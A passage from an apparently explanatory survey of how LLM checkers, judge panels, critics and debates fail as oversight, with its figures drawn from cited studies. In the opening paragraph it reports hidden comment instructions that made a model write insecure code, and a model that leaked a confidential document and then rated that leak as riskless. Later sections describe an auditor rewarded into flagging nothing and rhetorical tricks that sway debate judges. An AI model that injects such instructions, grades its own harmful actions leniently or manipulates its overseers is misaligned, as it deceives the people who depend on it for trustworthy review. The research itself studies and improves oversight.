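Some of the changes could matter in practice. In one test, the researchers used instructions hidden in a project's comments to make the model write insecure code. Models were up to five times more likely to approve the resulting patch when it appeared in their own turn of the conversation. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after leaking it itself. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room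 to reason had no consistent effect.

For code, the bias was strongest when the model had actually written the patch it was checking. When the researchers placed another model's patch in the checker's own turn, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tests a checker on a fixed set of other models' patches could therefore miss the bias. For computer-use actions, though, ratings also became more lenient in some cases where the model hadn't chosen the action.

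Telling a model who wrote the work had much less effect. In new conversations, the researchers described the same insecure patches as the model's own, as another model's, or without naming an author. Each model's average ratings for the three descriptions typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. Moving the work to a new conversation therefore removes the effect of the model's own turn, even if the prompt names the author. But it doesn't remove the leniency in the medical study, where every check was already in a new conversation.

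### Naming a person or a model as the source

Stating who wrote a text can matter more when the checker has to choose between two texts. Panickssery and colleagues labelled each summary in a pair with its source, then swapped the labels. On one of their two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labelled as their own, even though they hadn't written it. The labels had no clear effect with the other dataset or with Llama 2.

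*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested the effect of stated sources on a much larger scale, but measured agreement with opinions rather than judgments of correctness. OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and a Mistral model rated 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics, such as lockdowns and healthcare. Each model rated every statement ten times, once without a source and once with each of nine stated sources, for a total of 192,000 ratings. The sources included the four models, an unnamed language model, and people from France, China and the United States.

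When no source was given, agreement averaged above 90% for every combination of rater and author. Telling a model that it had written the statement lowered its agreement in three of the four cases and raised it slightly for o3-mini. The three decreases are the opposite of what a simple preference for statements labelled as the model's own would produce. The true author made little difference, although Mistral and o3-mini agreed slightly more with their own statements when no source was given.

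Attributing a statement to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. The drop was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, which was developed in China, at about 6 points across all topics and 24 points on international politics. It gave one statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% agreement when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China", explaining that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. At least in that case, the model was judging whether the stated author ought to hold that opinion rather than judging the statement itself.

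## Checkers from the same family, and panels of judges

Starting a new conversation doesn't help with a mistake that the model would make again from scratch. One alternative is to have one or more different models check the answer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared models checking their own answers, answers from their own family and answers from other families. They used 37 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 lines, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and nine benchmarks ranging from Sudoku to general knowledge. The checker saw a problem and a "student's" answer, reasoned step by step and called the answer correct or incorrect.

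### Verifier gain

A checker's accuracy is a poor guide to how much it improves a system's answers, so Lu and colleagues measure verifier gain:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − solver's accuracy

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and a checker accepts 90% of its correct answers. If the checker also accepts 40% of the wrong ones, then out of 100 answers it accepts 54 correct and 16 wrong. About 77% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 17 points. If the checker instead accepts 70% of the wrong answers, it accepts 54 correct and 28 wrong, and the gain is only 6 points.

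Stricter checkers produce larger gains, even at the same sensitivity. The checker with the 17-point gain has the same error rates as Checker B in the opening section. Checker A, which is equally sensitive but stricter, would gain 30 points with the same solver, because 36 of the 40 answers it accepted would be correct. However, it would reject 60 of every 100 answers, compared with 30 for B.

Lu and colleagues also use gain to predict how much accuracy improves when a system keeps asking the solver until the checker accepts an answer. This prediction can be too high. For example, a solver with 60% accuracy that always gives the same answer to a given problem will stay at 60% however often the checker rejects its answers. In a test of 144 solver–checker pairs, gain predicted the actual improvement better with ten attempts than with three, which makes it useful for ranking pairs. Lu and colleagues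 treat gain as an upper limit on the improvement.

### Checking oneself, one's family and others

Models gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more from checking answers from their own family, and most from checking answers from other families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves or their family, but slightly fewer from other families.

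Lu and colleagues then measured the similarity of two models' written solutions by converting the text into numerical vectors and comparing their directions. The checker accepted more wrong answers when the solutions were more similar, both within and across families. Across families, the gain also fell as similarity increased.

They attribute the small gains from self-checking to strong models already checking their work while solving. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. If so, the remaining mistakes are ones the model has already missed once. However, counting phrases is a rough measure, and the comparison covers only four families. Models can also fail to benefit for other reasons. In *Verification Mirage*, all six small models were lenient towards their own errors, and five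 rounds of self-correction fixed only 1.5% to 5.9% of initially wrong answers.

Part of the advantage of checking other families may come from weaker solvers rather than lower similarity. When a strong model checks itself, the solver is always strong, whereas its average for other families includes weak solvers. Checking improves a strong solver's accuracy less because fewer of its answers are wrong. With the checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, the gain falls from 17 points to 5 if the solver's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%. Zhou and colleagues also found that strong models' mistakes are harder for almost any checker to catch. A fairer test would compare different checkers on the same solver's answers.

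The family labels are also imprecise, because the four DeepSeek models count as a separate family even though they are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its larger R1 model. This may have made checking across families look less useful than it would be with less similar models.

Gains also varied by task and were larger in mathematics and logic, where checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku by applying the rules, but confirming a fact from memory takes the same knowledge as supplying it.

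### Why similar models pass each other's mistakes

A checker that would have made the same mistake is likely to mark it correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied this by using one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for other models. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer only if it would have chosen that answer itself. Its false acceptance rate is therefore the fraction of the solver's missed questions that the judge also misses, multiplied by how often their answers match when both are wrong. If the judge misses half of those questions, and its wrong answers match the solver's 60% of the time, it accepts 30% of the solver's wrong answers.

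That 60% is the average Kim and colleagues found among 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. Models picking at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. Among 349 models on a harder set of questions, mostly with ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

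A judge of this kind overrates models weaker than itself because it accepts the mistakes it shares with them, and it underrates stronger models because it rejects their correct answers on questions it gets wrong itself.

Choosing a model from another developer only partly avoids the problem. On the four-option questions, two models from the same developer were about 2 points more likely to give the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Accuracy had a larger effect. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both missed. On the harder set, sharing a developer added about 7 points and sharing an architecture 8, more than the 5 points added by above-average accuracy.

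Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure the similarity of two models with a score called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement). They use the probabilities each model assigns to the options to calculate how likely the two are to choose the same one. They subtract the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy, then divide the result by the largest excess possible. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

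For example, two unrelated models that are each right on 70% of four-option questions would both be right on 49% and choose the same wrong answer on 3%, so they would agree on 52%. If two models with the same accuracy agree on 76%, they exceed that baseline by 24 of a possible 48 points, so their score is 0.5.

Nine judges then marked 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. Goel and colleagues note that these correlations don't show that similarity causes the higher marks, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without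 also changing its ability.

They also compared 130 models and found that more capable models from different developers were more similar to each other. If this continues, each new generation of checkers will catch more mistakes overall but may be worse at compensating for another model's weaknesses.

### How much evidence a panel adds

A panel of judges can cancel out individual mistakes by voting, but only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that 100 people chose most often.

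The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge, Qwen3-32B (71.8%). In a simulation, nine judges with the same individual error patterns but independent mistakes reached about 94%.

Kohli summarises the overlap with a formula from survey statistics:

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If the errors are independent, r is 0 and the panel counts as k judges. If all the judges err on exactly the same items, r is 1 and the panel counts as one judge. The formula comes from the variance of an average, because correlation makes the panel's average error rate vary as much as that of a smaller panel of independent judges.

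With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the effective number is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. As the panel grows, the number approaches 1 / r, so even a hundred judges with this correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent judges.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. No rule for combining the votes, including the minority veto, can recover the right answer when no judge has given it. Even when the judges were unanimous, 29 of their 319 verdicts (9.1%) were wrong. The judges also tended to make the same kind of mistake. On the pairs that all nine got wrong, 51% of the mistakes were verdicts of contradiction. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy raised the panel's score by only 0.2 points.

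Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings, because people often disagreed about the sentences. But ambiguity can't explain all of them, because the effective number was still only 2.7 on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

### Accurate judges share more of their errors

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 when choosing between two answers. The ten were really five small open models, each used with two different prompts. The researchers also tested newer models. These are the results on 400 pairs from RewardBench, with ties counted as mistakes:

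| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open judges | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| Six frontier and five open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, yet they shared more errors than the three Gemini models did. Adding weaker open models to the frontier ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups made different mistakes.

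The table also shows that the effective number doesn't measure quality. By this count, the ten open judges provide more independent evidence than the three most accurate models, but their majority verdict is far worse. On a second dataset on answer safety, the mixed panel did best, at 71% versus 68% for the three most accurate models.

Wrong labels could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors. Suppose 4% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, and three excellent judges otherwise make independent mistakes on 4% of the pairs. All three will usually be marked wrong on the mislabelled pairs, which alone would give their errors a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues report that randomly reversing up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation, but they tested this on the ten open judges, which make genuine mistakes much more often. Wrong labels could also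 exaggerate the trends that Kim and Goel and their colleagues found.

Ignoring shared errors can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. In one set of comparisons, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference in 79% of samples, while a test that treated each pair of answers as one observation found one in 52%.

### Mixed results for reviewers from other families

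Kohli's results suggest that mixing developers on a panel is a weak safeguard. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different developers, and the highest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60). Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families gave an effective number of 1.9, lower than for the full panel.

Some evidence does favour using a second model as the checker. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure the second model's perplexity on the first model's answer, which is how improbable the words are under that model, rather than asking it for a verdict. For example, when Llama 3 8B incorrectly wrote that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, Qwen2.5-7B gave that year a low probability.

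On general-knowledge questions, this signal separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. It worked between models of similar size from different families. However, when the questions came with a supporting passage, Llama 3 8B's own perplexity (0.89) predicted errors better than Qwen2.5-7B's (0.77). The method can't catch a mistake to which both models assign high probability.

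A second model can find different errors in longer work. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written in Korean by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. Of the 85 errors that Claude or GPT-5.4 found, both found only 35.

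The benefit may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its difference from Claude, because the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. The scoring may also have been unfair to Claude. An automatic matcher compared findings with Korean descriptions of the errors, but in its first run Claude wrote 20 of the 30 reviews in English. More than two thirds of each reviewer's findings matched no planted error. Some of these may have been real faults, but a second reviewer probably adds false findings as well as useful ones.

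Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, show how much depends on the particular auditor. Qwen2.5-72B answered multiple-choice questions containing a misleading cue, such as a claim that most people or leading experts favoured a certain option. Another model then read its reasoning and gave the final answer. The table shows final accuracy for each type of cue:

| Auditor | Majority opinion | Expert opinion | Irrelevant remark | User's opinion | Average |
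|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 66.5% | 95.5% | 65.5% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 82.8% | 94.0% | 64.0% | 82.4% |
| GLM-5 | 57.5% | 71.5% | 93.0% | 89.0% | 77.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5% | 62.0% | 90.5% | 82.5% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5% | 58.5% | 79.0% | 69.0% | 62.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% | 60.5% |

Only GPT-4o clearly raised the average. Kimi-K2.5 was the worst auditor, at 40%, although it resisted the majority cue better than any other model when it answered alone (87.5%). Kimi and Qwen each scored far higher alone than Kimi did as an auditor, so shared errors can't explain the result. Reading Qwen's reasoning may have misled Kimi.

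The model that differed most from the others, Kimi, was not the best auditor. The researchers measured how similarly the models behaved using five test prompts, and found GPT-4o about as close to Qwen as models from the same family are to each other. When Qwen2.5-72B audited its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 80.7%, higher than with four of the five outside auditors. These results aren't directly comparable, because the first answers came from a different model, and nobody tested Qwen2.5-72B as an auditor of its own reasoning.

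Wang and colleagues got the best results by using labelled examples to choose an auditor for each type of misleading cue. This approach reached 88.4% on new questions, compared with 82.4% with GPT-4o as the auditor for every type and 80.5% with no auditor. The approach assumes the developer knows which type of cue a question contains.

The clearest negative result comes from fact-checking. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave open models from three families the same evidence for 300 claims. In their "Tribunal", two models propose quotations that bear on the claim, and a program checks that the quotations are real. An auditor then judges what each quotation establishes, without being told which model proposed it or for which side. The program derives a verdict from the remaining quotations, or abstains.

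The auditor's model largely determined the outcome, but using one from another family did not make the verdicts more accurate or more independent of a single judge's. Between 77% and 81% of the verdicts were correct with every auditor. All the models read the same passages, so a misleading passage could mislead them all.

Asking the same model repeatedly did about as well as using the Tribunal. The smallest judge, with 9 billion parameters, was right on 186 claims. A majority vote over five of its readings, with the passages in a different order each time, raised this to 196. Replacing the judge's verdict with the Tribunal's whenever the Tribunal reached one gave 195, at a similar cost.

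### Different thresholds and new evidence

A model from another developer may be stricter or more lenient without judging more accurately. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 was strict when checking coding agents, often treating optional conditions as requirements, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research tasks, GPT-5.4 became more permissive and Claude was the strict one. Replacing Claude with GPT-5.4 could therefore reduce false acceptances on coding tasks and increase them on research tasks.

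A model can be a useful checker of its own work when it has new evidence. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes a system that compares several attempts at a task and settles each disagreement by looking up a source or repeating a calculation. A separate step challenges the points on which all the attempts agree, since they may share a mistake. The checker also uses a list of past failures, which can help it notice a requirement that every attempt missed.

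## Critics and debates used for scalable oversight

In most of the cases so far, the checker's verdict was final. In scalable oversight, a person or a weaker model usually makes the final decision after reading a critic's list of faults or a debate between two models. This judge can overrule a biased critic, but only on points that the critic or a debater has raised.

### A critic trained on planted bugs

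OpenAI built CriticGPT from GPT-4 in 2024 to help people review code written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers. For each bug, the contractor wrote a description, as if reporting it in a code review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The same contractor then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model to predict how highly a person would rate a critique, then trained CriticGPT to score well on the reward model.

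Planting the bugs gave the raters something definite to look for. On unaltered code, raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, and critics trained only on those comparisons did much worse.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the paid reviewers, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On bugs that ChatGPT produced naturally, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

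CriticGPT produced far more nitpicks and invented bugs than people did, though fewer than ChatGPT. In one example, a function was supposed to open files only inside a given directory. CriticGPT correctly identified that the check would also accept a directory with a similar name. It then criticized the function for opening files as read-only, although the request did not rule that out.

Both test sets contained only code with a known bug, so the study gives no false rejection rate. The closest evidence comes from ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a contractor had already rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem with one of these answers, a contractor who read the critique found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially in 24% of cases. When a second contractor rated such answers without a critique, the figure was 6%. The critic was therefore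 good at finding answers worth rechecking, unless some contractors lowered their ratings only because the critique persuaded them. Even so, in about three quarters of the cases where the critic reported a problem, the contractor didn't find a serious one.

### A setting for strictness

McAleese and colleagues could change how much CriticGPT complained without retraining it. Their search procedure makes the critic quote a passage from the answer and comment on it, then samples four continuations and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. After four rounds it has 28 candidate critiques, and it picks the one with the highest value of

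reward model's score + length bonus × number of passages quoted.

A larger bonus selects longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more spurious ones. The bonus therefore works much like the criterion c, except that it changes the number of complaints about an answer rather than the verdict on it. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which produced between two and five comments on average. They didn't know which would be best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have required a separate round of data collection for each.

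Before the search, the trained critic raised fewer spurious points than ChatGPT but could be less thorough on natural bugs, partly because it had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A critic can therefore miss an error because its training data contained few examples of that kind.

The researchers also gave contractors the critic's comments as a first draft. The contractors often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often added their own. The resulting critiques were about as thorough as the critic's alone and contained fewer invented bugs, mainly because the contractors removed bad complaints.

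The critiques did not significantly help contractors judge solutions to hard competition problems. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose between a correct and an incorrect program without running either, and an early version of the critic usually couldn't find the bug.

### How a critic's bias passes through a judge

The effect of a judge can be calculated for Checkers A and B from the opening section, now used as critics on 1,000 claims of which 50 are wrong. Suppose the judge reads only the flagged claims and upholds 90% of the sound flags and 20% of the unsound ones. The error rates of the whole scheme are then

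false rejection rate = critic's false rejection rate × 0.2

false acceptance rate = critic's false acceptance rate + (1 − critic's false acceptance rate) × 0.1.

| | A alone | A with judge | B alone | B with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claims rejected | 380 | 76 | 95 | 19 |
| Wrong claims passed | 5 | 9.5 | 20 | 23 |
| False rejection rate | 40% | 8% | 10% | 2% |
| False acceptance rate | 10% | 19% | 40% | 46% |
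| c | −0.51 | +0.26 | +0.51 | +0.98 |

In both schemes, the judge removes four fifths of the false rejections. It can't reduce the false acceptances, because it never reviews errors the critic didn't flag, and it adds a few by dismissing correct flags. A judge that reviews only the critic's flags can only make a scheme more lenient than the critic alone.

This changes which critic is better. Without a judge, A was better than B only if a missed error did more than 19 times as much harm as a false flag. With the judge, using A wrongly rejects 57 more claims than using B but passes 13.5 fewer errors, so the break-even ratio falls to about four. A critic should therefore be stricter when a competent judge makes the final decision.

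A takes more of the judge's time than B because it sends 425 flags and B sends only 125. Nearly nine in ten of A's flags are unsound, and a person who reads hundreds of them may start dismissing the sound ones too. The judge may also trust the critic too much. If the judge upheld 90% of the unsound flags, A's scheme would wrongly reject 342 correct claims, and the judge would have corrected hardly any of A's bias.

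A judge can also reject a wrong claim for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that most oversight experiments focus on whether the judge reached the right verdict, and much less on whether it found the real flaw. A critic that objects to everything would do well on verdict accuracy whenever the answer was wrong.

### Reviewing answers that nobody flagged

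The natural remedy for unflagged errors is to also review a random sample of unflagged answers. This would show how often the critic misses errors, including the kinds it has learned to ignore.

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged claims is better for estimating how many errors were missed than for correcting them. Of the 575 claims that A leaves unflagged, 5 are wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain fewer than one error on average. If new claims kept arriving with the same error rate, a reviewer would need to read about 340 unflagged claims to have a 95% chance of encountering an error. For B, which leaves 875 claims unflagged, 20 of them wrong, the reviewer would need to read about 130.

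Still, the judge can use the reviews that a lenient critic saves to sample unflagged claims. If it used 300 extra reviews to check B's unflagged claims, it would review 425 claims in total, as many as with A. If it recognised 90% of the errors in that sample, it would catch about six more, leaving 17 undetected instead of 23. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the reviewer would have no flags to show where to look.

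Sampling has a second advantage when the critic is itself trained with rewards. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model a "solver" that answers questions and an "auditor" that decides which answers to send to a costlier review, such as a debate. They give the lowest value of all to a "silent failure", a wrong answer that the auditor lets through. If the solver is right with probability p, the auditor's expected gain from flagging an answer is

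(1 − p) × reward for a catch − p × penalty for a false flag − cost of the review.

With a reward of 1, a penalty of 0.3 and a cost of 0.1, for example, the auditor maximizes its expected reward by flagging nothing once p exceeds about 69%. It therefore stops flagging just when the solver has begun to look reliable. Agarwal and colleagues respond by adjusting the rewards repeatedly during training. Random review would also address this weakness, since its rate doesn't depend on the auditor's rewards.

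### Two models argue and a weaker judge decides

In a debate, two models defend different answers and attack each other's. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute, so that a judge who couldn't answer the question alone can still tell which side is right.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and any quotations, which a program checked against the text. After three rounds, the judge chose one of two answers. The paper compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

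| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Making the models more persuasive improved the judge's accuracy in debates but reduced it in consultancy, where nobody was there to object.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy on nine tasks, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models as judges, the weakest of which was Gemma 7B. Debate beat consultancy, and a large part of debate's benefit came from giving the judge information it lacked. On tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, such as mathematics and logic, weaker judges did about as well or only slightly worse when they answered the question themselves.

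Kenton and colleagues also let the stronger model choose which answer to defend. In consultancy, judges tended to accept its choice whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued the other side, judges rejected far more of the model's wrong answers, but also somewhat more of its correct ones. The opponent's effect therefore came at least partly from making judges less willing to accept the model's answers in general.

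### Length and order in debates

Debate judges compare two arguments, so the biases found in pairwise comparison can recur. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge a tournament between debaters who wrote about 100, 200 or 300 words per argument, and the longer arguments won more often. They may have won partly because they contained more evidence, but the researchers had also seen judges favour long arguments that were worse. The researchers therefore asked for 100 words and discarded any argument under 70 or over 150. Consultants could write twice as much per turn, so that judges read about the same amount in either format.

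Model judges also changed their verdict when the same two answers swapped places, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did so the most. Human judges showed little sign of this bias. Lower confidence wasn't a reliable sign of it, because GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes more than 98% confident in both of its contradictory verdicts. Khan and colleagues therefore ran every model judgement in both orders.

Kenton and colleagues also found position bias, with more in debate than in the other formats, but they conclude that testing both answer orders isn't necessary. Doing so reduced the variance in accuracy but didn't change the average. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the experiments ordered answers differently. According to Kenton and colleagues, the 2024 story experiment always put the correct answer first when it used a single order, so any position bias directly affected measured accuracy. Kenton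 and colleagues randomized the order, so a judge's preference for the first answer raises accuracy on some questions and lowers it on others, and these effects offset each other.

Randomizing the order is enough for comparing two oversight methods, but a developer who uses individual verdicts to accept or reject answers still makes some wrong decisions because of the order.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

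By 2026 there was clearer evidence that an opponent can help even when the judge sees the whole problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a format in which one model proposes and defends a solution, a second copy of that model agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model rules on the solution. Neither copy has to defend an answer it would otherwise reject. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, for which a program can check whether a solution is correct.

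The baseline was the same format without the critic. The gain below is in macro-F1, the average of the scores for identifying correct solutions and for identifying wrong ones. The last column gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it had checked the claims itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from the critic (points) | Judge checked claims: without → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
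| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.3 to +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairings that benefited, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points while false rejections stayed roughly level, so the judges had become more sensitive.

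According to Elasky and colleagues, a judge gains from a critic only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treats the critic's objection as a claim to check. The two judges that gained nothing had critics no better than themselves, and often just summarised what the critic had said. Five pairings are too few to show which condition matters more, or whether both simply reflect stronger models.

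The successful judges scored within three points of the critic, which suggests that they had largely adopted its verdicts. This helps as long as the critic is better at checking solutions than the judge. But the critics erred mostly by accepting wrong solutions, and a judge that follows the critic will tend to accept them too.

Argument after the opening statements added almost nothing, since judges who read only those statements agreed with judges who read the full debate on 94% to 99% of verdicts. The judge's improvement came from one independent critique, and adding a second model to argue for its own solution didn't close the gap on the programming problems. For a single verdict, this kind of debate is therefore equivalent to a critic and a judge, and the calculation for A and B applies to it. Rebuttals could still matter if the debaters were being trained.

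### People as judges of debates

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., October 2026), 369 people each read one debate between two models about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as adding an extra supporting reason to make its case longer, using needless jargon, committing logical fallacies or anchoring the reader on an early impression. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

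The evidence supports an effect of the tricks taken together, but not of any one of them. Estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, and none was statistically significant. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six model judges and backfired with none, so a typical attempt at manipulation may have a smaller effect.

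The order of speaking made a larger difference. People were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They therefore chose the first speaker almost as often when that side was wrong (59%) as when it was right (63%).

That comparison is much weaker evidence than its statistical significance suggests. The experiment used only four stories, and the correct side always came first in two of them and second in the other two. If the two mysteries with the correct side first were easier, the result would look the same. The effect of the tricks doesn't have this problem, because Liu and colleagues applied them to both sides of every story.

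These judges did far worse than the people in the story experiment, who were right 88% of the time and showed little position bias. People in the story experiment may have done better because they could rely on quotations that a program had verified. In the detective debates, judges whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But better judges may look for the evidence anyway, so pointing people to it might not help. Judges also seemed to do better when they noticed a trick, but only 30% correctly identified the side using one.

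### Overseers who already know the model's answer

Judges in these debates didn't know which answer the stronger model believed. In practice an overseer often does, and may also know that the model is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied this situation by giving 192 people four difficult questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5 as much as they liked and answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

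People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71% with the model's help, but the model alone scored 75%.

In the published counts, the model was wrong in 192 cases and people reached the right answer in 72 of them, so their false acceptance rate was about 63%. Their overall accuracy implies that they rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers. These rates give a d′ of 0.6 and a c of +0.6, so people were poor at telling the model's mistakes from its correct answers and clearly tended to accept both.

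Even the 72 successes overstate how well people detected errors. In 20 of them, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people had noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. The others included slips and apparent guesses.

Half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer, much like a one-round debate. This made them less likely to move towards the model's answer and more accurate when that answer was wrong, but it did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. At least part of the change was a shift away from accepting the model's answers, three quarters of which were correct. Adding an opponent caused a similar shift in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. Offering money for good questioning had no detectable effect.

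In a second study, participants checked long answers by GPT-4 with their own online research, and some also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to do it. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones, after their research, and the guidance gave no overall advantage. Access to outside evidence does little to help people catch errors if they mainly notice evidence that agrees with what they have read.

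Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment, in which people chatting with an unreliable assistant scored higher than both the assistant alone and themselves unaided. On the general-knowledge questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right. This fits a simple strategy in which participants answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. It doesn't show that longer conversations did harm, because hard questions probably led to longer conversations.

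A person who answers the questions they are certain of and copies the model on the rest can score higher than either would alone. This involves no real oversight, because the person never judges whether the model's claims are true. Suppose the person is certain of 30% of the answers, and the model is right on 70% of questions, whether or not the person knows the answer. The person gets the 30% right and gains another 49 points by copying the model on the rest, for a total of 79%. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

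The reanalysis covers only the general-knowledge test, and the second test, on long stories, also showed a gain. The version of *Confirmation Bias* published in 2026 states that its negative results apply to the simple methods tried and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. The results do give later experiments a harder baseline to beat, which is simply deferring to the model.

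### Biases that debate cancels and biases it leaves

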